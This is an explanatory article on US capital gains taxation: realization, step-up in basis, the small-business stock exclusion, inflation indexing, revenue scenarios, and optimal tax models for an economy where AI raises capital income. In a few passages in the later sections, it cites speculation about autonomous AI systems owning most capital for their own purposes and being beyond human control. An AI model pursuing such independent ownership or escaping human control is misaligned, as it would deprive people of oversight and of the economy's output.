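# Capital gains taxation when artificial intelligence raises the return to capital

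## How capital gains are taxed today

A capital gain is the rise in the value of an asset, such as a share, house or painting, above what its owner paid for it. Most countries tax capital gains, and most of those do so only when the owner sells, so an owner who never sells may never pay. This rule could matter much more than it has so far if artificial intelligence (AI) shifts income from wages to the owners of AI companies, because much of that income may come as a rise in the price of shares that nobody sells. The United States is the main case because many of the largest AI companies and their owners are there, and its federal rules show most of the difficulties.

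### Income for the tax collector and income for the economist

According to the US Internal Revenue Service's *Topic no. 409, Capital gains and losses*, almost everything a person owns for private use or investment is a capital asset. The owner's basis is generally what the asset cost. When the owner sells the asset, the taxable gain is the proceeds minus the basis. Tax lawyers call the sale a realization. A gain on an asset the owner still holds is unrealized, and with narrow exceptions the owner pays no federal income tax on it.

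Economists usually define a person's income in a year as what the person consumed plus the change in the person's net wealth, a definition that goes back to Robert Haig and Henry Simons. Under this definition, a gain counts as income whether or not the asset is sold. The Treasury Department's *Tax Expenditures Fiscal Year 2027*, an official list of tax breaks and what they cost, starts from the same definition but accepts realization, the practice of taxing gains only when assets are sold, as part of the normal tax system.

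Suppose a founder's shares in her AI company cost her almost nothing, were worth $700 million in January, and are now worth $1 billion. She also spent $1 million of her salary over the year. Her Haig-Simons income for the year is $301 million (the $300 million gain plus the $1 million she spent), but her taxable income is only her salary. If she sold all her shares, she would owe about $238 million, which is the top federal rate of 23.8% on nearly the whole $1 billion. She doesn't plan to sell, so she owes no tax on the gain now, and she benefits from each year of delay. She can borrow against the shares to spend more, since a loan is not income.

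Lawmakers have mostly practical reasons for taxing gains only at sale. A sale sets a price and gives the owner cash to pay the tax. While the founder's company is private, the $1 billion is an estimate, perhaps taken from a funding round in which investors bought a few percent of the company on better terms than her own shares carry. To tax her on this year's $300 million, the IRS would have to defend that estimate, and she would have to find $71.4 million, possibly with no buyer for her shares. The Peter G. Peterson Foundation, a group concerned with the federal debt, expects that taxing gains every year would require annual valuations and would probably take significant IRS resources.

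These arguments are about administration, not whether the $300 million is income. They are much weaker for shares with a daily market price and ready buyers, but the same rule applies to those shares as to assets that are hard to value or sell.

Realization also lets investors choose when to take losses. Without the limit Congress set, an investor could each December sell the investments that had lost value, deduct the losses from salary and keep the investments that had gained. According to the IRS, capital losses can offset capital gains, but only $3,000 a year of any excess can reduce other income, and the rest carries forward.

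In one respect, present law taxes too much by the economist's standard, because it ignores inflation. Ehsan (2026), in *Trump's Team Is Weighing an Investor Tax Break*, gives the example of a stock bought for $1,000 in 2005 and now showing a gain of $4,000. Raising the basis to about $1,600 to account for higher prices would cut the taxable gain to $3,400. White House officials planned to meet on December 4, 2026 to discuss making that adjustment by executive action, though on the eve of the meeting no order or text existed. The obstacle is a 1992 Justice Department opinion that the Treasury has no authority to make the change by regulation. A congressional research report that Ehsan cites put the ten-year cost at $955 billion if the change covers assets people already own, and $165 billion if it covers only new purchases. The change would do next to nothing for the founder, whose basis would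 be almost zero even after adjusting for inflation. The benefit would go to people who paid substantial sums for their shares long ago.

### The rates

A gain on an asset held for more than a year is long-term and is taxed at a lower rate. The Congressional Research Service's *Capital Gains Tax Options* (2026) gives the current schedule: 0% at low incomes, 15% for a single person with taxable income above about $49,450, and 20% above $545,500 ($613,700 for a married couple). A further 3.8% tax on investment income applies to single people above $200,000 and couples above $250,000. The founder would pay the 20% rate plus this tax, or 23.8% in total. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025 did not change this schedule.

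The top income tax rate is 37% on both wages and short-term gains, and 20% on long-term gains. Very high wages are also subject to 3.8% in Medicare payroll taxes, counting the employer's share, and gains to the 3.8% net investment income tax. These surcharges roughly offset each other, so the difference in treatment is mainly the gap between 37% and 20%.

That comparison leaves out corporate tax. A corporation pays 21% federal tax on its profits, but it can deduct the wages it pays. On $100 of profit, the company pays $21 and keeps $79, which should raise the value of its shares by roughly that much. A top-rate shareholder who then sells pays 23.8% of the $79, or $18.80. The two taxes total $39.80, a little more than the $37 of income tax on $100 of wages at the top rate. People who defend the lower rate on gains often cite this calculation, and its arithmetic is correct.

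It does assume that the company pays the full 21% and that the shareholder sells, and neither assumption is safe here. Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026), in *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI*, point out that technology companies have been especially aggressive in booking profits in low-tax countries, and that the 2025 law lets a business deduct the whole cost of new equipment in the year it buys it. Shares in a young AI company can also rise for years before it earns the profits investors expect. Buyers presumably pay less for the shares because the company will owe tax on those profits, but the Treasury has not yet received any of that tax. If the founder keeps her shares, the 21% corporate tax is the only one of the two taxes that applies to the profits. For this reason, Wamhoff and colleagues favor stronger taxes on shareholders but want a stronger corporate tax as a backup.

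Her heirs may never pay the second tax either. When an owner dies, the heirs' basis becomes the asset's market value on that date, a rule known as the step-up in basis. If the founder dies with her shares worth $1 billion, her children start with a basis of $1 billion. They can sell immediately at that price and owe no income tax, so the $238 million in tax is never collected. If she instead gives them the shares during her lifetime, her old basis passes to them with the gift, according to the Treasury Department, so the tax is only postponed.

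The estate tax is separate from the capital gains tax. The Tax Foundation's *Replace the Estate Tax with Capital Gains Taxation at Death* gives the top rate as 40% and the exemption as $15 million ($30 million for a couple). The founder's estate would owe close to $394 million on her shares if she left nothing to a spouse or to charity and did no planning. But an estate of the same size built from taxed salaries would owe the same amount, so the estate tax does not close the tax gap between gains and salaries.

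### Three people with shares in one company

How much tax a shareholder pays depends heavily on how the shares came into his or her hands.

The founder received her stock when the company was just a name and a plan. The law taxes stock received for work as pay, but hers was worth almost nothing then. She reported that tiny value, and all the growth since has been capital gain. Some of the billion is surely a reward for her own work, but the capital gains rate applies to that part too.

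An engineer who joins later gets stock as part of her pay. Often the company promises her shares that become hers, or "vest", after she has worked for a set time. On the day they vest, their full market value counts as wages. If that is $1 million and all of it falls in the top bracket, she owes $370,000 in income tax, whether or not she sells any shares. Her basis is then $1 million. If the shares rise to $3 million before she sells, the extra $2 million is a long-term gain, and she owes $476,000 on it. Only this later growth is taxed like the founder's gain. The engineer's case somewhat weakens the practical argument for taxing gains only at sale, because Congress already taxes her on shares she has not sold. Someone has to value the shares, and the company commonly withholds some of them to cover the tax.

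An early investor buys shares with money that has usually been taxed already, and pays the same 23.8% on the gain as the founder. The investor may also qualify for the small-business stock exclusion in section 1202 of the tax code, which can eliminate part or all of the tax. Congress made the exclusion more generous in 2025. For stock issued after July 4 of that year, the Treasury Department says investors can exclude 50% of the gain after three years, 75% after four and 100% after five. No one can use the three-year tier before July 2028. At that tier, the taxable half of the gain faces a rate of up to 28% plus the 3.8% surtax, for a total tax of up to 15.9% of the whole gain.

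The exclusion is capped for each company whose stock the investor holds. K&L Gates' *Amendments to Section 1202 Tax Exclusion* (2025) gives the cap as $15 million or ten times the investment, whichever is greater. The ten-times limit matters for very large gains. Suppose an investor put in $5 million and sells his stake for $105 million after five years. He excludes $50 million of his $100 million gain and pays $11.9 million on the rest, half of what he would owe without the exclusion. Greenberg Traurig's *Qualified Small Business Stock QSBS Regime Expanded* explains that shares acquired on or before July 4, 2025 stay under the older rules, which have a $10 million cap in place of the $15 million one and give no exclusion to anyone who sells before five years. Most people who are already rich from AI shares bought them before that date.

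The founder may also qualify for the exclusion, but her basis is almost zero, so the limit of ten times basis doesn't help her and she gets the flat cap. Even a $15 million exclusion would save her only about $3.6 million of the $238 million she would owe in tax, so 23.8% is a close estimate of her rate.

The company must also be small when it issues the stock. EY's *Final tax reconciliation bill expands small business stock exclusion* (2025) reports that the 2025 law raised the limit on its gross assets from $50 million to $75 million, with later adjustments for inflation. Its first investors keep the exclusion even if the company later grows to a trillion dollars. The company must be an ordinary US corporation, and the investor must have bought the shares directly from it.

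An AI developer that raises several hundred million dollars in its first funding round immediately exceeds the asset limit, so even the investors in that round don't qualify for the exclusion. A smaller company can stay under the limit for longer because research spending that it deducts immediately no longer counts among its assets. In an example from McDermott Will & Emery's *OBBBA brings changes to Section 1202 capital gains exclusion*, a company spends $40 million on research, is left with $20 million of counted assets, and can raise another $55 million and still qualify.

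When the company lists on a stock exchange, the listing itself does not realize a capital gain for any of the three. In a typical listing, the company sells new shares to new investors. The founder keeps the same shares, which now have a public price, and her gain remains unrealized. She and the investor owe tax only on what they choose to sell. Rohatyn (2026), in *Rich Americans should welcome higher capital-gains taxes*, wrote of that year's giant listings that almost none of the new wealth would arrive as a paycheck. That is right for founders and investors but less so for employees. Many private companies promise employees shares that vest only once the company lists or someone buys it. For those workers, the listing can trigger a large wage tax bill, because the shares they receive count as pay rather than as a capital gain.

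### What the tax raises and what the preferences cost

The federal government collected $270 billion from capital gains in 2025, or 0.9% of GDP, according to the Peter G. Peterson Foundation. That is about a tenth of the $2,656 billion in individual income tax given in the Congressional Budget Office's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026). The corporate income tax brought in $452 billion. Revenue from gains swings with the stock market and with people's decisions to sell. It fell by 49% from 2008 to 2009 and rose by 64% in 2021.

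The Peter G. Peterson Foundation estimates that the lower rates and the step-up cost the federal government $370 billion in 2025, well above what the capital gains tax raised. All individual and corporate tax breaks cost $2.2 trillion that fiscal year, according to estimates from Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation reported in the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *JCT Projects Tax Expenditures Will Be $2.3T in 2026*.

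Congress would collect less than $370 billion by ending the preferences, because people would sell less at a higher rate. The Treasury Department warns that its own estimates of this kind assume that nobody changes behavior. The figure is too small in another respect, because it leaves out the tax postponed on unsold shares. Official estimators accept realization as normal, so they do not count that postponement as a preference. While the founder is alive and keeps her shares, her billion dollars adds nothing to either the revenue figure or the cost figure.

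## How AI could raise capital income, and how much of it present taxes would reach

People who expect AI to bring "higher returns to capital" may mean a higher yield on new investment, larger rents, a jump in share prices or a larger capital share of national income. These can move separately, even in opposite directions, and only some of them produce capital gains.

### Four kinds of higher return

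The yield on new investment is what an additional dollar spent on machines earns in a year. If AI makes a new data center or robot more productive, companies compete for money to build more of them, so savers can demand a higher return. Anyone with new money to invest benefits, including people who have never owned shares in an AI company.

A rent is a return above the normal return, the minimum needed to make someone willing to save and invest. An AI developer earns a rent if no rival can match its model and it can charge far more than its costs. Competition can remove that rent even as AI spreads through the economy. In their essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Trammell and the podcaster Patel point out that most of the growth the railroads made possible went to people buying and selling goods, and much less to the railroads' owners.

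Share prices jump when investors learn that future profits will be larger than they had expected. The gain goes to those who already hold the shares, because later buyers pay the higher price and can expect only the going rate of return. Much of the founder's $1 billion presumably came from investors raising their estimates of her company's future profits.

The capital share is the part of national income that goes to owners of capital rather than workers. It can rise without anyone earning a higher rate of return. Suppose an economy has income of $100 and capital of $400 that returns 7.5% a year. Capital earns $30, a 30% share. If saving triples the capital to $1,200 and income doubles to $200, the same 7.5% return yields $90, a 45% share. Owners' income has tripled, but existing stock need not have risen in value. If companies raised the money by issuing new stock, the buyers' tax basis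 is what they paid, so they owe tax on dividends but have little or no capital gain.

### How profits can rise while share prices fall

The simplest formula for the price of a share assumes that its dividend grows at a constant rate forever:

P = D / (r − g)

Here P is the price, D is next year's dividend, g is the dividend's growth rate, and r is the discount rate, the yearly return investors demand for holding the share. A share that will pay $5 next year, with growth of 3% and a discount rate of 8%, is worth $5 / 0.05, or $100.

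Suppose AI raises the growth rate to 5%. If the discount rate stays at 8%, the price jumps to $167. But people who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, so companies may have to offer them a higher return. If the discount rate rises to 11%, the price falls to $5 / 0.06, or $83, and existing shareholders lose 17%. The price then grows by 5% a year. It takes nearly four years to get back to $100, and more than nine to catch up with the price the share would have had without AI. Until it catches up, shareholders owe more tax on their dividends and less on any shares they sell than they would have without AI. After ten years, the dividend is 21% larger than it would have been.

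Trammell and Patel expect the dividends of a broad index fund to grow but accept that stock prices may fall, citing work by Trevor Chow and two co-authors. In an early version of that work, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish call the effect of faster growth on share prices unclear, because it depends on the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which measures how readily people move spending from one year to another when interest rates change. In the simplest model, without risk, the discount rate equals people's impatience plus the growth rate divided by this elasticity. With an elasticity of two thirds, each extra point of growth adds 1.5 points to the discount rate, as in the example above, and prices fall. With an elasticity above one, the discount rate rises by less than growth does, and prices rise. In an online appendix,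 Chow and colleagues report the economist John Cochrane's view that the realistic case is the one where prices fall, though they print the condition for it backwards.

The discount rate on shares can rise even if safe interest rates don't. Caleb Maresca of New York University models an AI that can automate most human labor, in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In his model, growth rises from 2% to 11% and the safe rate falls to near zero, but the extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%. Chow and colleagues note that fear of a government takeover of AI companies could also hold down share prices.

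Total capital gains need not rise in step with total profits, but one company can do far better than the market. If the founder's expected dividends became ten times larger while the gap between r and g doubled, her stake would be worth $5 billion.

### Who would own the new capital

Trammell and Patel's main claim is that full automation would make inequality grow without limit unless governments redistribute. They take the idea from the economist Thomas Piketty, whose 2013 book argued that wealth tends to concentrate from one generation to the next. They think he was wrong about the past, but that wealth probably will concentrate this way in the future.

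Trammell and Patel argue that machines have so far needed workers. A third hammer adds little when a person has two hands, so accumulating capital lowered its return and raised wages. They say this is why capital's share of income in rich countries stayed between 20% and 40%, and they cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies which found that, at least in the United States, capital does not easily replace labor. Once robots can do every job, or supply a substitute that customers will accept, extra machines no longer need extra workers, and capital's share heads toward 100%.

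Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that capital's share of income could rise a long way but argues that 70% is very different from 100%. For labor's share to vanish, either machines must replace people perfectly in every task or capital must keep growing forever. Investors add machines only while the return covers what they require for waiting, perhaps 3% a year, plus the value the machines lose. AI hardware could lose 30% of its value a year, because each new generation of chips makes the last one obsolete. New machines would then have to earn 33% a year no matter how many already existed. If the return fell below that, capital would stop growing faster than the economy, and workers would keep some share of income.

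*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) finds a similar condition in a different model, in which the capital share approaches 100% only if human thinking stops being essential to production. If AI remains a tool, the AI industry's share of income rises for a while and then shrinks. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, doubts that any lasting shift of income toward capital is likely. It expects most displaced workers to move into new occupations, as they did in earlier waves of technology, and advises lawmakers against redesigning the tax base around a fall in labor income.

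The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, thinks Albrecht's reply misses the point because the scenario assumes that machines have already replaced people. He reads Trammell and Patel fairly, but Albrecht is concerned with the decades before that point, when tax law also has to work. A rise in the capital share to 70% would be enough to disrupt a tax system that relies heavily on wages. The share has risen recently, and Trammell and Patel put it as high as 44% in the US nonfarm business sector, though they note that it is lower and flatter for the whole economy. Neither figure isolates the effect of AI.

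The argument also depends on the rich continuing to save more than other people, as they have historically. Trammell and Patel say the reason they save more doesn't matter, because if nearly all income comes from investments, whoever persistently saves the most grows richer relative to everyone else. In the past, rising wages let other families catch up, and spendthrift heirs broke up fortunes. Full automation would prevent families from catching up through wages, and family trusts can limit what heirs spend.

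Mowshowitz agrees that inequality would then grow without bound, but only if people remain the main owners of capital and someone keeps enforcing their property rights, however large the fortunes. The essay leaves both assumptions unstated, and he thinks both are unlikely to hold. He expects that AI systems, if the law let them own property, would soon out-invest everyone and own nearly all of it. His objection applies mostly to a distant and extreme future. The saving premise affects taxes sooner, because an owner who saves nearly all of her return has little need to sell, so a tax collected at sale reaches little of her gain in any one year.

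A further premise is that large fortunes earn higher returns. Piketty's evidence came from American university endowments between 1980 and 2010, where the biggest funds earned the highest returns, apparently because they could pay for better managers and make more kinds of investment. That evidence may not apply to families, and Trammell and Patel concede that AI could narrow the gap by making it easier to value intangible assets, such as a company's private technology, or to pool small savings. They also accept that fast-growing young companies have made fortunes for people who did not start out rich, but they expect this to stop when the entrepreneurs are machines that somebody owns.

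Finally, Trammell and Patel stress that much AI wealth builds up in private companies, which ordinary savers can't buy into directly. By their figures, private firms' share of US corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. The giant stock market listings of 2026 have since weakened this premise, and savers could already own part of some private companies indirectly, as Microsoft's shareholders do with OpenAI. But people who buy shares once a company lists get none of the gains made before then. Later gains would not spread very widely either, because ownership of public shares is so concentrated. In 2023 the wealthiest 1% of American households owned 54% of the public stock that households held, and the bottom half owned 1%.

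Trammell and Patel therefore conclude that governments will need a steeply progressive tax on capital. Albrecht replies that workers would pay much of it through lower wages. Economists have also tried to estimate how much the present tax system would collect, which is a separate question from whether to tax capital more.

### What the federal government would collect

Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, add four AI scenarios to the Congressional Budget Office's long-term forecast. In that forecast, federal debt rises from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% in 2056. They do not assign probabilities to the scenarios. Productivity here means total factor productivity, the output that businesses get from a given amount of labor and capital.

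| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Fall in number of workers | Who gets the extra income | Debt after 30 years, relative to forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to present income | 39 points of GDP lower |
| More inequality | 0.5 points | None | The richest fifth, from work and capital | 49 points lower |
| Job losses and new jobs | 0.5 points | 2% | The richest fifth, from work and capital | About 49 points lower |
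| Capital wins | 1 point | 6% | Capital owners in the richest fifth | 49 points lower |

In the scenario where capital gains most, GDP is 35% higher than in the forecast, compared with 16% in the other three scenarios. Yet debt falls no further than in the scenario where the richest fifth gains from both work and capital, which has about half the extra growth. This is because Dynan and colleagues assume that the government collects 15% of AI's extra capital income, well below the 25.9% that the richest fifth of households pay on average in federal taxes.

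Dynan and colleagues build the 15% from rough estimates. For new investment that earns only the normal return, they use a tax rate of 10%, based on Budget Office estimates of about 6% for equipment and 21% for structures. Rents and income from existing assets are taxed more. On $100 of such profit, the company pays $21 in corporate tax and the shareholder pays an effective capital gains rate of 9% on the remaining $79, or about $7, for a total of $28. The 9% is a third of 25.9%, reduced to account for tax deferral and the step-up in basis. They assume that half of AI's capital income comes from new investment at the normal return and half from existing assets and rents, so the combined rate is the average of 10% and 28%, or 19%. They then lower it to 15% to account for tax evasion.

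In a second version, the same extra income goes to the richest fifth as a mixture of wages and capital income, and the government collects 25.9% of it. Debt ends up 94 percentage points below the forecast, at about 81% of GDP, which is lower than today. The government collects $10.90 more on each $100 of extra income than in the first version. Over thirty years of growing extra income, that adds up to roughly 42% of GDP, most of the 45-point difference in debt between the two versions. Interest on the missing revenue could explain the rest.

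The 9% rate on capital gains explains a little over two fifths of the difference between 15% and 25.9%. If shareholders paid the full 23.8% on every gain as it arose, the tax on rents and existing assets would rise from 28% to 39.8%, and the overall rate would rise from 15% to just under 20% with the other steps unchanged. The reduction for evasion explains more than a third of the difference, and Dynan and colleagues give no calculation for it. The overall rate is most sensitive to the assumption that AI's capital income is split evenly between normal returns and everything else. The same steps would give a rate of about 8% if all of that income came from new investment that just covered the cost of funds, and about 22% if it all came from rents and existing assets.

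The 25.9% comparison rate is an average over all of a household's income, but an extra dollar of wages is taxed at the household's top rate, up to 37%. If AI mainly raised high salaries, debt might fall by more than 94 points. No particular person would pay the 9% rate; the founder, for example, would pay either the full 23.8% or nothing, depending on whether she ever sold.

Taxes also explain little of why growth reduces debt in these projections. Of the 39 points in the shared-gains scenario, 30 come from federal spending growing more slowly than GDP and only 2 from higher revenue relative to GDP. Social Security, for example, raises current retirees' benefits to match prices, not wages. Dynan and colleagues warn that Congress has usually kept much other spending in line with GDP, so part of the improvement may never happen.

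In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, written for the Tax Policy Center, Gordon and Patel conclude from these scenarios that taxing capital income more effectively would do more for the budget than a new tax on AI. The two versions of the capital-wins scenario support their view that the rate is important. They also write that debt falls most when AI eliminates jobs and the gains go to the top, but the estimates don't show this, because debt falls by the same 49 points in the more-inequality scenario, which has no job losses and half the extra growth.

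The tax system now covers about 60% of the inflation-adjusted economic income of the top 0.1%, counting unrealized gains as income, according to an estimate by Liscow that Dynan and colleagues quote. That group includes highly paid professionals and people who sell assets regularly. For the founder, with a $300 million gain on shares she kept, the share would be far below 60%. If AI produces more fortunes like hers, the group's average share will fall.

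Forecasts over shorter periods also show AI raising revenue, though by less than the same growth would have raised in the past. The Budget Lab at Yale modeled a rapid boom with GDP growth of 3.3% a year and a falling labor share. In that scenario, federal revenue in 2030 would be $216 billion higher than otherwise, about a tenth of that year's projected deficit of $2.2 trillion, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026). Business Report's *AI could boost the economy, but can it help fix America's debt?* adds that the shift of income toward capital roughly halves the revenue gain.

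An earlier Budget Lab exercise, described by Axios (2026), examined what displaced workers might cost the government. Debt reaches 118% of GDP in 2035 without an AI boom, and about 100% with faster productivity growth and full employment. If many workers leave the labor force despite the faster growth, debt reaches 108% with modest support for them, and 112% if the government pays each one about as much as an average retirement benefit. The smaller workforce and the more generous support together cancel about two thirds of the reduction in debt from faster growth.

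Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, estimate that a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity could cut annual deficits from roughly 6% of GDP to 2%. Five side effects could offset more than half of that improvement: a shift from higher-taxed wages to lower-taxed capital income, longer lives, more people on income support, higher interest rates and an AI arms race. Their results depend far more on GDP growth than on any other assumption they vary.

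The 28% rate on rents depends on companies reporting profits and paying corporate tax on them. In a framework for future tax policy published by Brookings, Korinek and Lockwood describe a hypothetical stage at which AI companies reinvest most of their surplus in data centers and power plants and show little taxable profit. Shareholders' returns would then come mainly from rising share values. If the founder's company did this and she kept her stake, the government would collect almost nothing from her or the company while her fortune grew.

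## Which part of a gain should be taxed

Whether the founder should pay more tax depends partly on where her gain came from. A rise in a share's price can include inflation, the normal return on the money invested, economic rent, and a revaluation because investors now accept a lower return. Economists would tax these parts differently, but a capital gains tax applies one rate to the whole gain.

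### One gain in four parts

The founder's own shares cost almost nothing, so a better first example is an outside investor who buys one share for $100, holds it for ten years while the company reinvests all its profits, and sells it for $500. Inflation runs at 2.5% a year. When he buys, investors demand a return of 8% a year on shares this risky. When he sells, that return has just fallen to 7%, and the company is about to pay its first yearly dividend of $20, which investors expect to grow by 3% a year. The dividend formula gives a price of $20 / (0.07 − 0.03), or $500. If investors still demanded 8%, the price would be $400.

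| Part of the $400 gain | Amount | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation | $28 | $100 growing at 2.5% a year for ten years |
| Normal return | $88 | $100 growing at 8% a year reaches $216; subtract the $100 and the $28 |
| Rent | $184 | The price at the old 8% return, $400, minus $216 |
| Revaluation | $100 | $500 minus $400 |

He pays 23.8% of the whole $400, or $95.20.

Calling the $184 a rent is a simplification, because part of it may be a reward for risk. If he had put $100 into each of five such companies and the other four had failed, he would only have recovered the $500 he invested.

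The first two parts of the founder's gain, inflation and a normal return, are near zero because her basis is near zero. The rest of her billion is rent, luck, revaluation and a reward for her own work that the law never taxed as pay.

### Inflation

If $128 buys only what $100 bought ten years earlier, an asset that rose from $100 to $128 has gained no real value. The arguments for taxing that $28 anyway are almost all practical. Gains are already taxed at a lower rate and after a long delay, and adjusting them for inflation without also adjusting interest would create a new tax shelter. Suppose someone borrows at 6% to buy an asset that rises by 6% a year. She breaks even before tax. But if she could deduct all her interest and owed tax only on the part of the gain above inflation, she would make a profit after tax.

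Supporters of indexing the basis to inflation spent much of 2026 looking for a way to achieve it. Ehsan reports that in March, lawmakers urged Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to index it by redefining the word "cost" in the section of the tax code that sets basis. By July, after Congress had left indexing out of a budget bill, some conservatives wanted the administration to act alone, according to *Conservatives eye using Treasury to index capital gains to inflation* (Halaschak, 2026). In August, President Trump was considering calling on Congress to cut capital gains taxes as a midterm election pledge, according to *Trump weighs call for capital gains tax cuts as midterm boost* (Wingrove, 2026). *Richest to profit in Trump's capital gain tax ideas for midterms* (Reilly, 2026) reported that the White House might also back a larger exemption for people selling their main home. The day after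 the White House meeting planned for December 4, the news site Common Dreams (2026), in *Trump White House Revives Talk of Massive—and Illegal—Tax Cut*, still described the plan as talk.

Most of the $955 billion cost of the broader version of indexing comes from covering assets people already own. The tax cut would therefore mostly reward past purchases, so it can do little to encourage new investment. A budget think tank that Ehsan cites estimated a similar cost after allowing for changes in investors' behavior. It also estimated that the broader version would save the top 0.1% of earners about $350,000 each in 2027 and the bottom two fifths nothing. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, supports indexing, arguing that taxing inflation discourages people from selling.

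Indexing also matters less when returns are high. In the example, inflation makes up 7% of the gain, and indexing would cut the tax from $95.20 to about $88.50. If the share had earned only 8% a year, inflation would make up 24% of the gain, and at 4% a year, 58%. So if AI raises real returns and inflation stays the same, taxing gains that only reflect inflation becomes a smaller part of the problem.

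### The normal return

The case for exempting the normal return is that taxing it penalizes people who spend later. Suppose someone saves $100 for thirty years at 5% a year after inflation. Untaxed, it grows to $432. With a 23.8% tax on each year's return, it grows to $307, or 29% less. Someone who spends the $100 immediately loses nothing. At a return of 15%, the same tax would reduce the final amount by 61%, so the penalty grows if AI raises the normal return.

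A consumption tax takes the same percentage whenever people spend, so it doesn't penalize waiting. On this basis, the economists Korinek and Lockwood (2026) argue in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that governments should spare the normal return, tax rents heavily where possible, and rely increasingly on consumption taxes as AI replaces labor. They prove that, in their model, a government that taxes the normal return can always make some people better off without making anyone worse off. It does this by abolishing that tax, raising the consumption tax to replace the revenue, and adjusting the wage tax so that an hour of work buys as much as before.

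A consumption tax also falls on existing wealth. A 25% tax on purchases is equivalent to a 20% tax on all wages and existing wealth. If the founder spent her entire $1 billion, she would get $800 million of goods and pay $200 million in tax. The tax would be the same whether her money came from skill, luck or monopoly.

Korinek and Lockwood expect AI to make this shift necessary because wage taxes will raise less. In their model, if capital's share of income reached 70% and people's willingness to work responded moderately to pay (an elasticity of 0.5), wage taxes could raise at most 26% of output, and only at a rate of 87%. They roughly estimate that a flat consumption tax would have to be about 37.5% to replace all current US taxes.

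Korinek and Lockwood allow an exception: the government should tax the normal return somewhat if it wants more redistribution than a consumption tax can achieve. Evasion and administrative costs may limit how high a consumption tax can go, and people can avoid it by doing more for themselves at home. The first small tax on capital moves a noticeable amount of money to poorer people while barely changing anyone's saving. Korinek and Lockwood also acknowledge that not all economists share their starting point. In 2011, for example, Peter Diamond and Emmanuel Saez recommended taxing capital income without exempting the normal return.

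Korinek and Lockwood imagine a later stage in which autonomous AI systems own most capital and use its output for their own purposes, so humans consume little of it. The government then has to tax the capital itself. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting a growing tree, because taking more now leaves less to grow. In their simplest version, the best yearly tax on capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4%. With 20% growth and people less willing to postpone consumption, the best tax rises to about 11%.

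This stage could also arise, they write, if a few people own the AI industry and are already so rich that they reinvest nearly everything. The founder comes close to doing this. She spends $1 million in a year when her shares rise by $300 million, so a 25% tax on her spending would raise $250,000. The argument for relying on consumption taxes is therefore weakest for the people who own the most capital, unless they or their heirs eventually spend it.

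Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, considers capital taxes much less radical than the theory suggests. Most countries already tax dividends, interest, capital gains and profits. He thinks they do so partly because such taxes make the economic system seem legitimate, a benefit that standard theory leaves out. He adds that somewhat lower investment would be a minor concern in a world of AI-driven abundance. But he doesn't try to measure legitimacy, and a tax being common doesn't show that it does more good than harm. He also asks why AI systems at the later stage would let anyone tax them if they really were beyond human control, and this doubt is harder to answer.

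Trammell and Patel accept that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid out equally, would not discourage saving in a fully automated economy. But wealth would still concentrate, because the tax takes the same share of every fortune and families that save more or earn higher returns keep pulling ahead. Preventing that requires a tax that takes a larger share of larger fortunes. They prefer to tax capital rather than make the consumption tax progressive, because the rich could delay their spending until a later government lowered the rate. They also want the ownership of capital itself to be spread more widely, because owning capital brings power.

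They concede that this tax would slow growth more than a capital tax does today. As long as machines still need workers, long-run growth depends on technology and not on how much people save. Suppose a tax cuts saving from 40% of output to 35%. In a standard growth model in which capital earns a third of income, output ends up about 6% lower than it would have been without the tax, and then grows as fast as before.

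Now suppose robots do all the work, each $100 of capital produces $30 a year, and $5 of the capital wears out. With 40% saving, capital grows by $12 − $5, or 7% a year. With 35% saving, it grows by 5.5% a year. After thirty years, output is 35% lower than it would have been with 40% saving, and the gap keeps widening. Trammell and Patel would accept such a loss because they see essentially no other way to limit inequality. Someone who cares mainly about the absolute living standards of the poor could reasonably refuse, since a large enough loss of growth would eventually leave the poor worse off too.

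Capital might also leave the country. With returns of 5%, an investor who redirects only new investment needs about a decade to hold twice as much capital in a low-tax country as in a high-tax one, but with returns of 100% it takes only a year. This risk is a stronger objection to taxes on factories and data centers than to a tax on the founder's gains, which she owes wherever her company builds.

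### Models that tax some capital and not other capital

Two other models from 2026 give different answers because their taxes are meant to correct different problems. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) models a government that can see what people earn but not what they could earn. If it redistributes too much from cognitive workers to manual workers, some cognitive workers will hold back and earn less. Traditional capital, such as machines and buildings, raises cognitive pay relative to manual pay. That makes holding back easier, because a cognitive worker can match a manual worker's income in fewer hours. AI narrows the pay gap, which makes holding back harder. The best policy in this model is therefore to tax traditional capital and subsidize AI.

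The result reverses once AI has cut pay for cognitive work so far that office workers consider manual jobs. Manual workers then have a reason to hold back, and the government should tax AI and subsidize traditional capital. In the model behind both results, people differ in the work they do well but not in their starting wealth, so it leaves out the main reason for taxing the founder. The taxes would also have to fall on the equipment that companies buy, since the government can't tell from a rise in a share's price how much of it came from chips and how much from buildings.

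*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, by the same three economists, concludes that once AI can do all essential work, the policies most likely to reduce inequality permanently are a basic income paid for by capital taxes and a grant of capital to everyone, because nearly all income would by then go to the owners of computers and robots.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) argues that every company automates too much, even from the owners' point of view. A company that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving in wages but bears only a small part of the lost spending, because the worker was also a customer of its rivals. In one illustration with many competitors, companies automate twice as much as would maximize their combined profits.

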